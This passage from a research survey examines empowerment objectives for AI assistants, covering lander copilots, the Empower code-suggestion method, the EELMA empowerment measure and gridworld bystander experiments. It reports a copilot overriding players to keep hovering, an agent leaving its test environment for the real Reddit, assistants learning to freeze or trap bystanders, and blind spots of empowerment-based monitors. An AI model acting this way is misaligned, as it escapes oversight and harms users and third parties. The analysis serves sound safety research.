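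The effect on players' sense of control is less clear. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the empowering copilot and 3.6 with the other, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The only difference that remained significant was that players agreed more strongly that the empowering copilot made parts of the task easier. They also gave it 4.5 out of 7 for often overriding useful controls. Some described having less command of the side thrusters in return for stability, but most players could use the steadier craft to get where they wanted.

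### Landing ends the pilot's options

The researchers in this study tried weights on the bonus from 0.00001 to 10 and used 0.001, which worked best. As they raised the weight, the copilot concentrated more on stability. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

The formula makes this behaviour almost inevitable. A steady craft in mid-air can go in many directions, so random actions lead to widely spread end points. The player wants to land, but landing ends the game and leaves her with no options.

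Whether the copilot lands therefore depends on how the bonus compares with the game's reward. The bonus accrues at every step, while the reward for landing comes once. Suppose, using invented figures, that landing earns 100 points and hovering produces a spread of 50 units at each step. With a weight of 0.001, hovering earns 0.05 points a step, or 50 over a game of 1,000 steps, so the copilot does better to land. With a weight of 0.01, hovering earns 500 points over the same game, so the copilot stays in the air.

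Du and colleagues could find a safe weight because they knew what the players wanted and could count successful landings. A designer whose assistant must serve unknown goals cannot measure success this way. The objective is not stable under optimisation, and in this case a reward for a known goal restrained it. A copilot that keeps the craft hovering also effectively controls whether it comes down, even though the player's measured options are at their maximum.

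Like landing, many ordinary choices reduce a person's later options, such as signing a contract, selling a house or committing to a career. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives the example of a family that chooses to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. Nobody would want an assistant to prevent that choice.

### Counting the states another agent can reach

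The lander copilot still learned from the player's task. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (2021), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques trained helpers that never learned the other agent's goal or received its reward. The helper watches that agent, called the leader, and learns to give the leader more choice.

They measured choice in three ways. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's future state, so it also accounts for how likely the leader is to reach each state. *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, and is by far the easiest to estimate.

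Suppose the leader is in a room of four cells and the helper opens a door to twelve more. Discrete choice rises from 4 to 16. If the leader ignores the door and keeps visiting the same four cells equally often, its entropic choice stays at 2 bits. If it walks straight towards a goal, its next action is certain and its immediate choice is zero. The measures that need less computation therefore share effective empowerment's weakness.

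The tests included gridworlds with a door and with a dead end, a foraging task, and a game of tag in which other agents chased the leader. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared their helpers with agents trained on the leader's true reward, which one would expect to do best. The helpers did about as well, and in some cases better. One possible reason is that success is rare early in training, so agents learn little from a reward for it, whereas the leader's range of choices changes at almost every step.

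This is stronger evidence for fully goal-agnostic help than the lander study, though every leader was a computer program. Franzmeyer and colleagues also describe a helper that blocked the leader's path, and counting states could encourage this. In two moves, a leader can reach 13 cells on an open floor but only five in a narrow corridor. If the leader is about to enter the corridor, a helper standing in the entrance puts a cell or two out of its reach now but keeps the count from dropping to five. If the leader's goal is at the far end of the corridor, the helper has kept it from reaching that goal, much as the hovering copilot kept players off the ground.

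### Learning a person's influence from experience

Simulating random actions has another drawback. It shows where a person would end up if she acted at random, which is seldom what she is trying to do, and in a complicated world most of the simulated sequences lead nowhere useful. Myers and colleagues, who wrote the 2024 paper with the family example, instead estimated *effective* empowerment from the person's actual behaviour. They called the method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR). It maximises

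$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $\pi_H$ and $\pi_R$ are the policies of the human and the robot, $a^H_t$ is the human's action at time $t$, and $s^+$ is a state from some random moment later on. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead that moment tends to be: a value of 0.9 gives an average of ten steps. The sum rewards the assistant for preparing situations in which the person will have influence later. A version that took whichever action was most empowering at each step did far worse.

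To estimate this quantity, the computer first records the person and the assistant acting together. It then trains neural networks to match each recorded moment with the state that followed it, chosen from a shuffled set. Researchers call this contrastive learning. To match well, the networks must learn how much more likely a given future state is after a particular moment than after an average one.

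One network, $\phi$, sees the current state, the robot's action and the person's action. Another, $\phi'$, does the same exercise without seeing the person's action, and a third, $\psi$, encodes the future state. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and the match between a moment and a future is the product of their two lists. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two matches:

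$$r=\big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^{\top}\psi(s^+)\;\approx\;\log\frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction compares the chance of this future given what the person did with its chance if we don't know what she did. Suppose she turns left or right equally often, and that with the garden gate open, turning left gets her into the garden 80 per cent of the time and turning right never does. Her overall chance of reaching the garden is 40 per cent, so when she turns left and gets there, the fraction is 2 and the assistant's reward is 1 bit. If the gate is locked and she ends up in the kitchen either way, the fraction is 1 and the assistant gets no reward. The assistant learns by trial and error to collect this reward, here by opening the gate. Its new behaviour changes what her actions can achieve, so the computer records more experience, retrains the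 networks and repeats the cycle.

### A theorem about the person's reward

Neither a large spread of end points nor a high level of influence guarantees that the person gets what she wants. Myers and colleagues proved a theorem that connects the two, and believed it was the first of its kind:

$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_H,\pi_R)^{1/2}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

$\mathcal{J}$ is the person's average reward over all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses better actions over worse ones, with zero meaning she acts at random, and $e$ is about 2.718. If her effective empowerment is high, her average reward cannot be very low. With $\beta=2$ and an effective empowerment of 0.04, her average reward is at least 0.27.

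The theorem holds only for a long enough horizon ($\gamma$ close to 1) and under three assumptions. The person must be *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the probability of her choosing an action rises exponentially with its value to her. Her possible goals must be spread evenly over all the states of the world. She must also be able to reach every state, given unlimited time.

The proof starts from the fact that, over a very long horizon in a world of this kind, no single step determines where she ends up. Her actions predict her distant future only because both depend on her goal, so they carry no more information about that future than about her goal. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions reveal her goal only to the extent that acting on it brings her reward. Myers and colleagues show that the information they reveal is at most $(\beta\mathcal{J}/e)^2$, and the theorem follows.

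This guarantee is only a lower bound on the person's reward, so an assistant could raise the bound from 0.2 to 0.3 while her actual reward fell from 0.9 to 0.6. The bound also falls as she becomes more competent. If $\beta$ is 10 instead of 2, the same effective empowerment guarantees a reward of only 0.05. The assumption of evenly spread goals means the result describes an average over imaginary people, most of whom have goals that no real person has. The assumption about reaching every state fits a game that restarts from random positions, but not a life in which some decisions are final, like the ones that caused trouble in the lander study.

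### Harder grids and a shared kitchen

Myers and colleagues tested their method on Du's grid with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, both methods ended up with similar rewards, although Du's learned faster. With more blocks, Myers's method did much better, while Du's did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Du's stand-in had freed the simulated person in at least 99 per cent of trials on the original grid, but these results show that the method's success depended heavily on how simple that grid was.

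The next experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen and must pass ingredients and dishes to each other. A program trained to imitate human players played the human's part. The table gives the average rewards in three kitchens. "Reward inference" is an assistant that tries to work out the person's reward from her behaviour.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
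|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The new method came first in all three kitchens. The random assistant matched or beat reward inference in two of them and came close in the third, so the new method's lead over reward inference reflects how badly inference coped with this game more than how well empowerment did. The new method's margin over the random assistant, between a fifth and two fifths, is the clearest measure of progress.

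In one episode in the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited until the simulated human had put an onion into an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. A cook who cared only about finishing dishes might well have topped up the fuller pot first. The objective instead rewards giving the human's actions more effect on what happens next, which the assistant did by following the human's lead.

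### One user and an assistant with little power

In all these systems the assistant serves a single person or leader. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that earlier work either paired an assistant with one simulated user or treated everyone else as an adversary, so it could not detect harm to a bystander. Only the lander study used real people, and their task was a game lasting at most a few minutes. An objective that works over ten steps may have quite different effects over ten years, when a person's options depend on her savings, her health and other people's decisions.

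The assistants were also very weak, able only to move blocks, pass onions or adjust a thruster. They had no way of acquiring resources, and none of the experiments tested whether they would accept being switched off. The results therefore bear on only one of the four kinds of stability, stability under optimisation, where the hovering copilot is evidence against the objective even at a very low level of capability. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant that can restrict the information in its own observations might raise its measured reward that way without helping anyone. Their method requires the assistant to see the person's actions, which is easy in a game but much harder in a home.

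Since 2024 the main line of work has moved away from robots. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* examined what happens to bystanders, and *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* adapted the objective to language models. Goal inference for robots has continued to improve. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) tested a new inference method on several scenes, including one outside its training, and 11 of 12 users preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering the robot without help. Users complained that one of the older systems "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal", so the problem Du and colleagues set out to avoid in 2020 remains. For a robot with a short and reliable list of goals, inference is still the better choice, as it was on their grid. The case for empowerment depends on situations where no such list exists, and its best results there still come from simulated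 people.

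## A coding assistant trained to leave decisions to the programmer

The first attempt to train an assistant this way for everyday work was for writing code. Many programmers use a tool that suggests the next lines of code, which they accept with a keystroke or ignore. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* starts from a common complaint about these tools: the assistant suggests a large block of code, and the programmer accepts it, then spends time fixing the one part based on a wrong guess about what she wanted.

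The researchers who developed ESR for the shared kitchen, joined by one more, proposed a remedy called Empower, which trains the assistant to write whatever is predictable and stop where the programmer has a real choice. An assistant could also ask her what she wants, and *CollabLLM* (2025) describes how to train one to draw out a user's intent over several turns. Empower was designed to avoid interrupting her.

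### The stopping rule

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole stretch of text. To make a training example, Empower takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and checks how much of the rest a language model could have predicted. It keeps the longest continuation that stays under a threshold $\eta$:

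$$i^*=\max\big\{\,i:\;-\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\big\}$$

Here $\ell_{1:n}$ is the program up to the cut, $\ell_{n+1:n+i}$ is the next $i$ tokens the programmer wrote, and $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability for them. The negative logarithm turns that probability into bits of surprise, so a continuation with probability 1 scores 0 and one with probability 1/16 scores 4.

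Suppose the cut falls here:

```
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in
```

The programmer finished the loop, then added a check for an empty list. The probabilities below are invented, and the table groups tokens to save space.

| Next piece she wrote | Probability of this piece | Probability of everything so far | Surprise so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| `numbers:` | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.04 bits |
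| `total += n` | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.16 bits |
| `if not numbers:` | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.49 bits |
| `return` | 0.80 | 0.14 | 2.81 bits |
| `0` | 0.40 | 0.06 | 4.13 bits |

The researchers used a threshold of 0.32 bits in their simulations, so a continuation needed a probability of at least 80 per cent. With that threshold, the example ends after `total += n`. The assistant learns from thousands of such examples to finish the loop and leave the programmer to decide what happens when the list is empty. It does not repeat the calculation when someone is using it.

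For their study with real people, the researchers raised the threshold to 4 bits, or about 6 per cent, because participants in a pilot tended to prefer it. In the table's example, an assistant trained with this threshold would also learn to write `if not numbers: return` and would stop only before the value. It would have made one of the programmer's two decisions for her, choosing an option to which the model had assigned a low probability.

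The rule adds up surprise over the whole stretch, so it doesn't always stop at a decision. Four bits of surprise can come from one choice among sixteen equally likely options, or from forty tokens in a row that the model predicted with 93 per cent confidence each. At the strict threshold, a run of tokens predicted with 95 per cent confidence each ends after the fourth, even if there is nothing to decide.

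Empower needs no user ratings or records of accepted suggestions. The method relies on the assumption that a programmer would have accepted text she went on to write herself. The researchers describe the necessary data as human-written text, but their experiments used text written by a language model, Gemma-3-27B, which attempted 4,138 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. They did not remove the failed attempts. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works when trained on people's own code.

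### What predictability has to do with empowerment

The researchers justify the rule through effective empowerment, here the information that the programmer's next token carries about the text that follows. That information cannot exceed the entropy of the token:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\ell^+\mid\ell_{1:n})=H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})-H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell^+,\ell_{1:n})\;\le\;H(\ell^H_{n+1}\mid\ell_{1:n})$$

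Here $\ell^H_{n+1}$ is the token she writes next and $\ell^+$ is the text at a later point. The subtracted term is the uncertainty that would remain about her token once the later text was known. If a model can predict the token, the token's entropy is low, so her effective empowerment is low too, and she loses little by letting the assistant type it. Calculating the entropy exactly would require averaging over everything she might have written, so the researchers instead estimate it from the probability the model assigns to what she actually wrote.

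The bound supports the first half of the idea, writing the predictable part for her, but gives much weaker support to the second. If $\ell^+$ is what the finished program does, her next token may be hard to predict and still make no difference, as when she picks one of sixteen names for a variable. If $\ell^+$ is the whole document, it still contains her token, so the subtracted term is zero and her effective empowerment equals her unpredictability. This is another form of the keystroke log from the first section, and a programmer who typed at random would score highest.

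### A simulated programmer

In the first tests, another language model played the programmer. It could see the problem, but the assistant could see only the code written so far. On each turn, the assistant made a suggestion, and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it and then added up to ten tokens of its own. They had up to 50 turns for each of 554 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated collection.

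The researchers compared Empower with the same assistants before training, both with and without a ten-token limit. They also compared it with versions trained to write the programmer's next 10 or 20 tokens regardless of content. The table gives the percentage of problems whose finished program passed every test.

| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Trained, 10 tokens | Trained, 20 tokens | Untrained | Untrained, 10-token limit |
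|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

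Empower came first in every row, although its lead over the best alternative in the fifth row is only about one standard error. It also came first on a stricter score that gives a correct program less credit for every token the programmer had to read or write. Acceptance was a poor guide to usefulness, since the Llama programmer accepted suggestions from the untrained, ten-token assistants more often than Empower's but solved fewer problems with them.

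The 2025 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* claims an average improvement of 192 per cent over an assistant with ordinary training. Its tables show roughly a doubling, with a gain as large as 192 per cent in only one of the six pairings. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the figure.

Two features of the simulation favour a cautious assistant. The simulated programmer could not change code once it was in the file, so accepting a bad suggestion did permanent damage. It was also instructed not to reject suggestions for being minor or short. The comparison does not include a programmer working alone, so we cannot tell whether Empower helped the programmer or only did less harm than the other assistants. With Gemma as the programmer, the pass rate was nearly the same for all three Empower assistants, as we would expect if Gemma did most of the work that determined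 whether the code passed.

### Eighteen people and two small problems

The researchers then recruited 18 people for a study. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player who walks around a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They spent up to 25 minutes on the problem alone, then up to 15 minutes on it with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was Llama-3.1-8B trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training and with a 20-token limit. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

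Fourteen of the 18 participants (78 per cent) said they would most enjoy using Empower. If people had no preference, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 1.5 per cent of the time ($p=0.015$). Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 94 per cent. Eleven of the 18 said Empower's suggestions were more relevant, which could easily be chance.

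Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of Empower's suggestions and 6.18 per cent of the untrained model's, a relative increase of 31 per cent. The reported $p$-value of 0.0002 is about what results from treating all of the nearly 10,000 suggestions as independent. Only 18 people took part, so the $p$-value overstates the strength of the evidence. Empower also made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person against 333. That works out to about 17 accepted suggestions per person from Empower and 21 from the untrained model, even though participants liked Empower better.

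Participants also deleted fewer characters afterwards with Empower, 9.6 per accepted suggestion against 12.9 with the other assistant, and 17 of the 18 said Empower needed less deleting. But Empower's suggestions were only about half as long, so if the accepted ones were of average length, participants deleted a slightly larger share of its text.

The study is reasonable evidence that people prefer a less intrusive assistant to this particular untrained one, on a short problem they have already worked on. The participants had spent up to 25 minutes on the problem, so they had a plan in mind and little use for anyone else's. The paper doesn't report how many of them solved the problem with each assistant or how experienced they were. The study also didn't include an assistant trained on fixed lengths, so it cannot separate the effect of the stopping rule from the effect of training in general.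 It also gives some reason to distrust the simulation, because the simulated programmers accepted between 32 and 67 per cent of Empower's suggestions, while real people accepted 8 per cent.

### Does it widen options or only avoid overstepping?

Myers's earlier robots changed what a person could do next, for instance by moving a block she could not move herself. Empower has a more modest effect. A programmer who is free to type anything can write the same programs with or without it, but it saves her some typing and brings her to the next decision sooner, which is valuable when her time is limited. It selects the point at which to stop, not the suggestion that would most increase what she can do.

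The rule also treats a choice as important when it is hard to predict, but how predictable a choice is often doesn't match how much it matters. If 90 per cent of programmers write a function that deletes files without asking for confirmation, the surprisal of that choice is only 0.15 bits, so the assistant can make it even under the strict threshold.

The hard decisions may be the ones an expert most wants to make herself. But a novice may have no idea what a function should do with an empty list, and an assistant that stops there leaves her with a choice she can't make. A good teacher would explain the alternatives, but Empower only learns to continue code. Its version of effective empowerment also sets the discount factor to zero, so it counts only the next step and leaves out whether months of use would make her a better or worse programmer.

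The objective is also less *stable under optimisation* than it looks, because what counts as predictable depends on the model making the predictions. The researchers kept the problem statement hidden from the model that judged predictability. A model that had read it, along with everything the programmer had ever written, could predict more of her program, so longer stretches would pass under the same threshold. With a perfect predictor of her behaviour, no part of the program would count as a decision to leave to her. The assistant would produce the program she would have written anyway, at least until its habits began to shape hers.

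The programmer remains in charge of the system as built. She can ignore every suggestion, delete what she has accepted and turn the assistant off, and it has no means of resisting, so the experiments don't test *stability under correction*. The researchers hope to build assistants that notice when a person would predictably take an action and take it automatically. If a manager had approved every invoice for a year, such an assistant would pay the next one without asking her. Whether this is domination depends on whether she can still find out about the payment and stop it, which a measure of predictability doesn't cover. The researchers warn that an assistant trained to empower itself would seek power in general, but argue that their focus on collaboration avoids the risk. That is a fair claim about a tool that suggests code, but a less convincing one about a tool that acts unprompted.

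### Measuring the influence of the agent itself

If assistants do begin to act on people's behalf, it would help to know how much influence they are gaining. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the effective empowerment of language models that browse websites or operate software tools. They wanted a measure of general capability that needs no list of test tasks. Their method, EELMA, uses records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw later.

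The calculation follows the successor-representation method of the previous section, with the agent in place of the person. Two texts can describe the same state in different words, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", and a program that counts outcomes would treat them as different states. EELMA therefore first converts each text into a short list of numbers, and learns to give similar lists to texts with the same meaning.

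On a small grid described in varied wording, EELMA's typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for direct counting. It was less reliable on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. In one test with reworded descriptions, its average estimate was 0.025 bits when the true value was 0.295.

Song and colleagues expected agents with more empowerment to earn more reward, averaged over many goals. In the two games, this held across different models, prompts and amounts of memory. When they stopped an agent from reasoning in writing before it moved, its empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid, and its reward fell too. They also tested four models on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. Empowerment and reward had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites but none on the shopping site, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices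 rather than navigating. Pooled over all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, too weak to rule out chance in such a small sample.

The measure failed outright in a simulated retail help desk, where every model solved fewer than one task in ten. The smallest models invented invalid commands, which produced varied error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

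Another anomaly is more useful for safety. On the imitation Reddit, the model Qwen2.5-32B did badly at its tasks but had a high score. In about 40 per cent of its runs, it left the test environment for outside websites, often the real Reddit. Song and colleagues treat this as artificially inflating the score, and it does if the score is used to measure task performance. But a measure of how far an agent's reach extends should pick up this behaviour.

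They also tested whether EELMA could detect an agent gaining access. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find the username and password on another page and enter them. GPT-4o, with memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. True mutual information is never negative, so the minus sign is an estimation error, but the gap was too large to be chance. EELMA was given no information that logging in mattered. The agent's instructions said where to find the passwords, so the experiment tested whether EELMA could detect new access, not whether it could detect an agent seeking power against its instructions.

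Song and colleagues suggest using EELMA to follow an agent's control while it is in use. They did not measure users, but one could estimate a user's effective empowerment from the same records and compare it with the agent's over time. A manager might ask for one of four reports, each equally often. If the agent writes the report she asked for, her request gives 2 bits of information about the outcome, and the agent's action adds nothing once we know the request. If it ignores her and picks a report at random, her effective empowerment falls to zero and the agent's rises to 2 bits. A steady shift from the first pattern to the second would be a warning sign that the balance of power was not stable.

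But if the agent ignores her and writes the same report every time, both figures are zero, although the agent decides everything. A monitor would therefore have to watch for a fall in the user's influence even when the agent's own score stayed low. Holding an administrator's password without ever using it does not raise an agent's score either, although the agent may still dominate the user. EELMA also does not capture influence that works through other people's beliefs and decisions, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, so an agent could persuade its user to do what it wants without reducing her measured influence.

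## When helping one person takes options from another

Unlike a coding assistant working on one programmer's file, a household robot works in rooms that other people use too. If it helps its user, a woman in a wheelchair, reach her kettle by pushing a box out of the kitchen doorway and into the hall, her brother may be unable to leave his bedroom. He is a bystander who is affected by the robot's work, although he may never have agreed to it.

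Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) raised this problem in *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, a one-page conference abstract about caregiving, where relatives and carers often share the home. They reported that maximising one person's empowerment could disempower others, and that they had extended the measure so that an assistant could help one person without harming another. Their full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, posted in November 2025, was less encouraging, because protecting the other person left the user somewhat worse off.

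They have since revised the paper with a fourth author, Zhang, and renamed it *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, which reflects a change in the argument. The first version tested only goal-agnostic assistants, on hand-designed grids, and presented the harm as a reason to doubt that such assistants are safer than goal-directed ones. The revision adds a theorem, 400 computer-generated layouts and a comparison with goal inference, which did worse. The harm therefore seems to come from serving one person among several, whatever method the assistant uses.

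### What counts as disempowering a bystander

Write $J_B^E(\pi_A)$ for the bystander's empowerment, added up over a whole episode, when the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$. The reference is an assistant that picks its actions at random. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

$$J_B^{E}(\pi_A)\;<\;J_B^{E}(\pi_{\text{random}})$$

When Yang and colleagues sorted layouts in the first version, they also required the user's empowerment to have risen, which excluded cases where the assistant made everyone worse off.

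A random assistant is an unusual baseline because it moves boxes about, sometimes trapping a person and sometimes freeing one. By this standard, an assistant can disempower a bystander just by ignoring him, if a random one would occasionally have moved the box blocking his way.

The theorem concerns repeated choices. If the assistant keeps choosing actions that help the user and harm the bystander, the losses add up, and the bystander ends the episode disempowered unless gains elsewhere outweigh them. Suppose that, compared with a random move, ten of the assistant's fifty moves each leave the bystander 0.2 bits worse off and five others each leave him 0.1 bits better off. Over the episode, he ends up 1.5 bits worse off.

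This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it does not show how often an assistant will face such choices. But it does show that the assistant can harm the bystander even if the two people want different things and nothing in its objective counts against him. The objective only has to leave out his empowerment, because then only luck will make up for what he loses.

To estimate a person's empowerment, the computer simulates many short futures for each action she could take. In each one, she takes that action first, then everyone moves at random, and the computer records her position after three steps. The estimate is the amount of information her first action gives about her final position. It treats all her actions as equally likely instead of using the probabilities that would maximise this information.

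The estimate also counts only position. If the assistant puts a box on the one cell the bystander wants to reach, the bystander's score barely changes because he loses only one cell out of several, even though he can no longer reach his goal. The researchers therefore also recorded rewards, giving each person a point for reaching their own goal.

### Four hundred small worlds

The test suite, Disempower-Grid, is open source. Each world is a 5-by-5 grid containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. A program scatters the walls, picks a starting cell with few open neighbours for the user, and shuts her in with boxes. It then tries to give the bystander a clear route to his goal, and discards the layout if it can't. The user therefore starts with a lot to gain, while the bystander has a lot to lose.

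Both people follow a standard route-finding program that looks for another route when a box blocks the path. In the first version, they followed policies that were learned alongside a random assistant and then fixed, so some of the bystander's losses might have come from his failure to adapt. The assistant trains for 1.25 million steps in 50-step episodes, and cannot see anyone's goal when maximising empowerment.

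The researchers tested four assistants with different abilities. The first walked about the grid and could push or pull boxes next to it. The second could only push them, so some of its mistakes were permanent. The third had no body and could move any box by one cell. The fourth could do the same and could also stop the bystander from acting for four steps.

The table shows the share of generated layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander in the revised study, at four levels of ability.

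| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot freeze anyone (three levels) | 43%, 56%, 31% | 49%, 61%, 58% |
| Can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The empowering assistant did less damage at every level, although 27 per cent is not a safe rate. More ability did not always mean more harm. The empowering assistant's harm rate was lowest when it could freeze people, while goal inference had its highest rate then. A more able assistant has more ways to free the user, and some of them spare the bystander, but the objective gives it no reason to prefer those.

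These figures establish that the effect is common in small worlds nobody arranged by hand, which the first version could not show. They are not forecasts for real homes, because every layout began with a trapped user and a percentage of layouts does not show how much the bystander lost in each one.

### Boxes, bottlenecks and freezing

Yang and her colleagues found four ways the bystander loses out. The assistant may block his goal, create a bottleneck, trap him, or freeze him.

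In one grid from the first version, the user started in a corner and the bystander in a hallway wide enough for one. The assistant pushed a box sideways, which gave the user more room but sealed the hallway. Stepping aside and leaving the box where it was would have helped her just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back once she was free, but it never did. The two people's interests did not conflict, and a person doing the same job would probably have noticed the man in the hallway.

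Restricting an assistant's abilities is a common proposal for limiting an AI's side effects, but it did little to protect the bystander in this grid. The version that could only push boxes helped the user less and still disempowered the bystander to a similar degree.

Freezing is a more direct attack. In the first version's example, an assistant rewarded only for the user's empowerment learned to freeze the bystander and did so more often as training went on. The freeze lasts longer than the three steps over which the researchers measured empowerment, so a person who has just been frozen has no empowerment by that measure. The user gains because a bystander moving nearby gets in her way and makes the results of her moves less certain. Freezing him makes those results more predictable, which raises her measured empowerment.

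The empowering assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 per cent of layouts, while the goal-inference assistant did so in 96 per cent, probably because their objectives value a motionless person differently. The goal-inference assistant is trying to get the user to one particular cell, so it gains whenever the bystander cannot wander into her route and loses nothing if he blocks cells she doesn't need. The empowering assistant is scored on all the cells the user could reach in the next few steps. A frozen bystander may be standing on one of those cells or blocking a corridor she might want, so freezing him sometimes lowers the assistant's score.

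The assistant harms somebody else while pursuing the user's actual goal, so mistaken guesses about that goal probably don't explain any of the harm. According to the revised paper's appendix, an assistant that maximises the user's chance of reaching her goal can see what the goal is. In Du's experiment with the trapped person, by contrast, goal inference failed when the list of goals was wrong.

The percentages measure only lost options, which is narrower than domination. An assistant that can freeze the bystander has that power in every layout, including those where he ends up no worse off, and he has no way to restrain it. *Stability under correction* might not help him either, because the assistant's principal is the user. If she likes how the boxes are arranged, her brother has to persuade her to let them be moved.

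### Adding the bystander to the sum

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise both people's empowerment:

$$\pi_A^{*}\in\arg\max_{\pi_A}\Big(J_U^{E}(\pi_A)+J_B^{E}(\pi_A)\Big)$$

$J_U^E$ is the user's empowerment over the episode. Yang and colleagues expected this joint objective to fail, and it did better than they expected.

The researchers tested the joint objective on variants of one hand-designed grid, not on the 400 generated layouts. The grid had a hallway and an assistant that could push and pull boxes. They kept its walls, boxes and starting positions, and made 110 variants by moving the goals and the keys that each person had to collect first. An assistant maximising only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96 per cent, far above the rates for empowerment in the table, because the bottleneck was built into the map. In the four exceptions,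 a goal lay in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't push the box there. The researchers ran the joint objective on the other 106.

The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and showed no significant change in the rest. (The first version's appendix lists 51 layouts with a rise and 55 without, which would make it 48 per cent.) Where his empowerment rose, it averaged 2.08 per cent above the level with a random assistant, and elsewhere it averaged 0.59 per cent below. The joint objective therefore left the bystander about as empowered as a random assistant would have, which was still a large improvement on being shut in a hallway.

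With the joint objective, the user's reward across the 106 layouts was significantly lower than with an assistant that served her alone, while the bystander's was significantly higher. In the original grid, both still did better than with a random assistant. The researchers tested the joint objective only where the ordinary one had done harm, so it is unclear whether it would also lower the user's reward where the bystander was never at risk.

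Adding up each person's options in bits gives the weaker party some protection. When outcomes don't depend on chance, adding bits is equivalent to multiplying the numbers of options. If an assistant can give the user 8 places and the bystander 1, the total is 3 bits. If it can instead give them 3 places each, the total is 3.17 bits, so it chooses the equal split. But if the unequal arrangement gives the user 16 places, the total is 4 bits, so the assistant chooses that and leaves the bystander with 1. The sum sets no minimum for the bystander, though giving extra weight to whoever has least can make an objective averse to inequality.

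The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what each bystander is able to do. That may be feasible for a brother who lives in the house, but much harder for visitors, and harder still for everyone on a hospital ward. Somebody also has to decide whose options the objective should include. Yang and her colleagues suggest that an assistant which accepts a lower reward for its user might be better aligned with society, but leave open whose interests it ought to serve. Customers may prefer to buy a robot that puts its user first.

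### When everyone has an assistant

The brother could get his own robot. Whether that solves the problem depends on how much each person's actions interfere with the other's.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats other agents' actions as noise on the line between a person's own actions and her future. In one dimension its formula comes down to

$$\mathfrak{E}=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{P}{N+I}\Big)$$

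$P$ is the strength with which a person's actions reach the outcome that person cares about, $N$ is ordinary noise, and $I$ is the strength with which other people's actions reach the same outcome. Suppose two neighbours each have a strength of 15, the noise is 1, and a fifth of each one's strength also reaches the other's outcome. An assistant multiplies the strength of one neighbour, its user, by four.

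| Who has an assistant | First neighbour | Second neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.12 bits | 1.12 bits |
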